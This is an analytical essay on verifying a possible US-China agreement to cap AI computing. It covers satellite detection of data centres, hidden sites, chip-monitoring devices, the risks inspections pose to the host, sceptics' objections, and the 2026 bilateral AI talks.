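Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building. The table combines their descriptions with the power rating of NVIDIA's servers. The last column assumes 40% of peak speed, as before.

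| H100s | Power of the servers | What is visible from above | Largest training run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A large campus | About 10^27 operations |
| 10,000 | About 13 MW | Rows of cooling towers beside a fairly small building | About 10^26 |
| 1,000 | About 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | About 10^25 |
| 100 | About 0.13 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 10^24 |

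Koopmanschap and Barten round the power figures for 10,000 H100s down to 10 megawatts and treat that as the smallest cluster satellites can reliably detect. A building for that many chips can have a floor area of only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of large cooling towers beside such a small building stands out.

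Their limit rests mainly on researcher Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But recognising a data centre in a sample of pictures is easier than searching a whole country for one, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce thousands of buildings to investigate. Clymer's result is therefore compatible with the Federation of American Scientists' doubts about finding unknown sites.

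The number of candidate sites also rises steeply as the limit falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts over a few years, but they could hardly visit 30,000 sites, most of which contain no AI cluster. The estimates are now old and probably miss many Chinese sites. SemiAnalysis recently counted more than 1,000 facilities in China alone, which suggests the true numbers are higher.

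Our hypothetical agreement asks for declarations of sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites could check the biggest declared sites but couldn't show that the list was complete. How much computing power a site could hide depends partly on its chips. A site with 10 megawatts of IT power would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but only about 4,800 at that of Horinger. As chips improve, a site just small enough to escape notice will hold more computing power.

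How much this matters depends on where governments set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes four proposals to ban training above a set size. Two set the limit at 10^27 operations, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Exceeding the highest limit within a year would take about 80,000 H100s at one or more sites, compared with about 80 for the lowest.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest limit, banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Some models that were already public in 2025 exceeded that, including DeepSeek-R1, whose training took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, so the chip rule would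 do much more to prevent banned runs than to prevent unmonitored ones. Satellites could not enforce the chip rule, and Scher and colleagues don't propose using them for that. They would rely on supply records, mandatory reports, informants, inspections and intelligence agencies from both countries.

Deliberate concealment makes all these thresholds less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and they say they have studied concealment only a little. Developers may also be able to spread a run over many smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

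Better training methods would make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Satellites could help to check a limit when governments signed the agreement, but they might no longer be able to do so even before the first review conference. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, although research would be even harder to police than chips.

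### Proving compliance without inviting an attack

Even if inspectors could find every site, the host might not want to let them in. Jane Vaynman, one of the two scholars behind the "dead zone" theory, and the political scientist Andrew Coe explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival can use the information against it. If no level of openness does both, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear inspections, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop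 on the Iraqi military.

Inspections could expose a data centre's owner to both attack and theft. A rival can already get the coordinates from a satellite image, but an inspector might also learn which halls matter most, how they get their power and how long repairs would take. Hendrycks and colleagues think that vulnerable data centres would help keep the peace, so they might not object to this, but the government that owned the data centre probably would. Theft is a bigger problem than it was with missiles, because a stolen model can fit on a portable drive. A model with a trillion internal numbers stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte.

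The technical proposals, if they worked, would let a state show an inspector what its chips were doing without revealing its models or other underlying information. A secure chip could report only that a job matched its declared description. A sealed processor beside the chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job without disclosing the contents. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique, could let a state prove that a statement about its computing was true without revealing anything else.

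These devices would also create new reasons for distrust. Washington would be reluctant to rely on a security feature made by Huawei, and Beijing on one made by Nvidia. Both sides could examine a separate device together, but a device connected to all the traffic inside a cluster would be a good place to hide a listening tool. Baker and colleagues add that a monitoring system could give too much power to whoever runs it, especially if it can switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. Nobody has yet shown that these devices would stop a determined government from cheating or stealing.

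### Limits on numbers and promises about purpose

Large visible clusters are most helpful for checking a cap on total computing capacity. Suppose each country's cap were 10 million H100-equivalents. A country at the cap that also had a hidden site with 100,000 would be 1% over, which would hardly alter the balance between the two countries. Each side could learn most of what it needed to know from the known sites and the chips traced to their owners. The same hidden site would matter a great deal under a ban on large training runs, since it could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about ten months.

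Seeing a cluster's buildings does almost nothing to help verify a promise about its purpose, such as a pledge not to plan military campaigns on civilian clusters. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods could eventually check, because an inspector who knew which model, data and code a cluster used could test them against the rule. The inspector would need the deepest kind of access and might still be unable to tell defensive cyber work from offensive.

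Governments could instead regulate something visible as a proxy for how computing is used. The ABM Treaty did this by requiring early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, which made the inland radar near Krasnoyarsk a clear violation. An AI agreement could require military computing to take place only at listed sites. But this rule would be harder to check because a military job, unlike a radar, can move from a listed site to an unlisted one in minutes.

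### Why each side doubts the other

Some American analysts think that no agreement with China is worth checking. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore them. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed everyone down, because it is behind in models and chips. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of arms agreements.

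Dodge and Hochberg also think that verification is close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day with "no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a note at the end, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the passage containing this argument, with editing by its human authors.) This is a strong argument against promises about purpose, but a weaker one against limits on quantity, because chips are an inventory. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, and a government that can track chips well enough to enforce those controls can already do much of what verifying a cap would require. Their examples of smuggling and of Chinese customers renting restricted chips abroad show that Washington doesn't yet track chips that well.

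The sceptics may be right that China would cheat, but the case for verification doesn't depend on trusting China. It depends on how the advantage China could gain by cheating before anyone noticed compares with the advantage it could gain with no limits at all. Under a high cap on total capacity, small violations would change little. Under a ban on the most dangerous training runs, one undetected violation could matter enormously, so the sceptics' case is much stronger.

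Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Verification researchers recommend this kind of remote tracking as one of the main ways to check an agreement, but some Chinese officials already see it as a way of spying. Beijing could also reasonably fear that a full list of its data centres and their chips would aid the hacking and tighter export controls that worried Li and Yang.

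A Chinese sceptic could also doubt that American promises will last. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A cap that froze both countries at current levels would also lock in the American lead, because the United States has far more computing capacity. Dodge and Hochberg say that limits would favour China because it is behind, but a Chinese official could object to a freeze for the same reason.

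### The talks in December 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no limits on computing. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the talks at their summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that in July former American officials recommended the talks partly as a source of insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Beijing could read that recommendation too and worry that the talks would expose its weaknesses, a problem similar to the one Coe and Vaynman describe.

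The first meeting took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the two official statements that are otherwise nearly identical, and neither passage mentions chips, data centres or inspections.

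On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sharing test methods would be a modest step towards verification. It might help the two countries agree on what makes a model dangerous, but neither would learn from it which models the other was training.

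Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. Because the promise is about conduct, satellite images of data centres can't help to check it. Even inspectors with access to every chip might not be able to check it, because a person who approves whatever the computer recommends is still involved.

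The two governments remain far apart on computing itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the time. For now, the incident channel may be the most useful result for anyone worried about clusters. A government that saw an unexplained campus in its satellite images could use the channel to ask about it, if both sides were willing to treat that as an incident.
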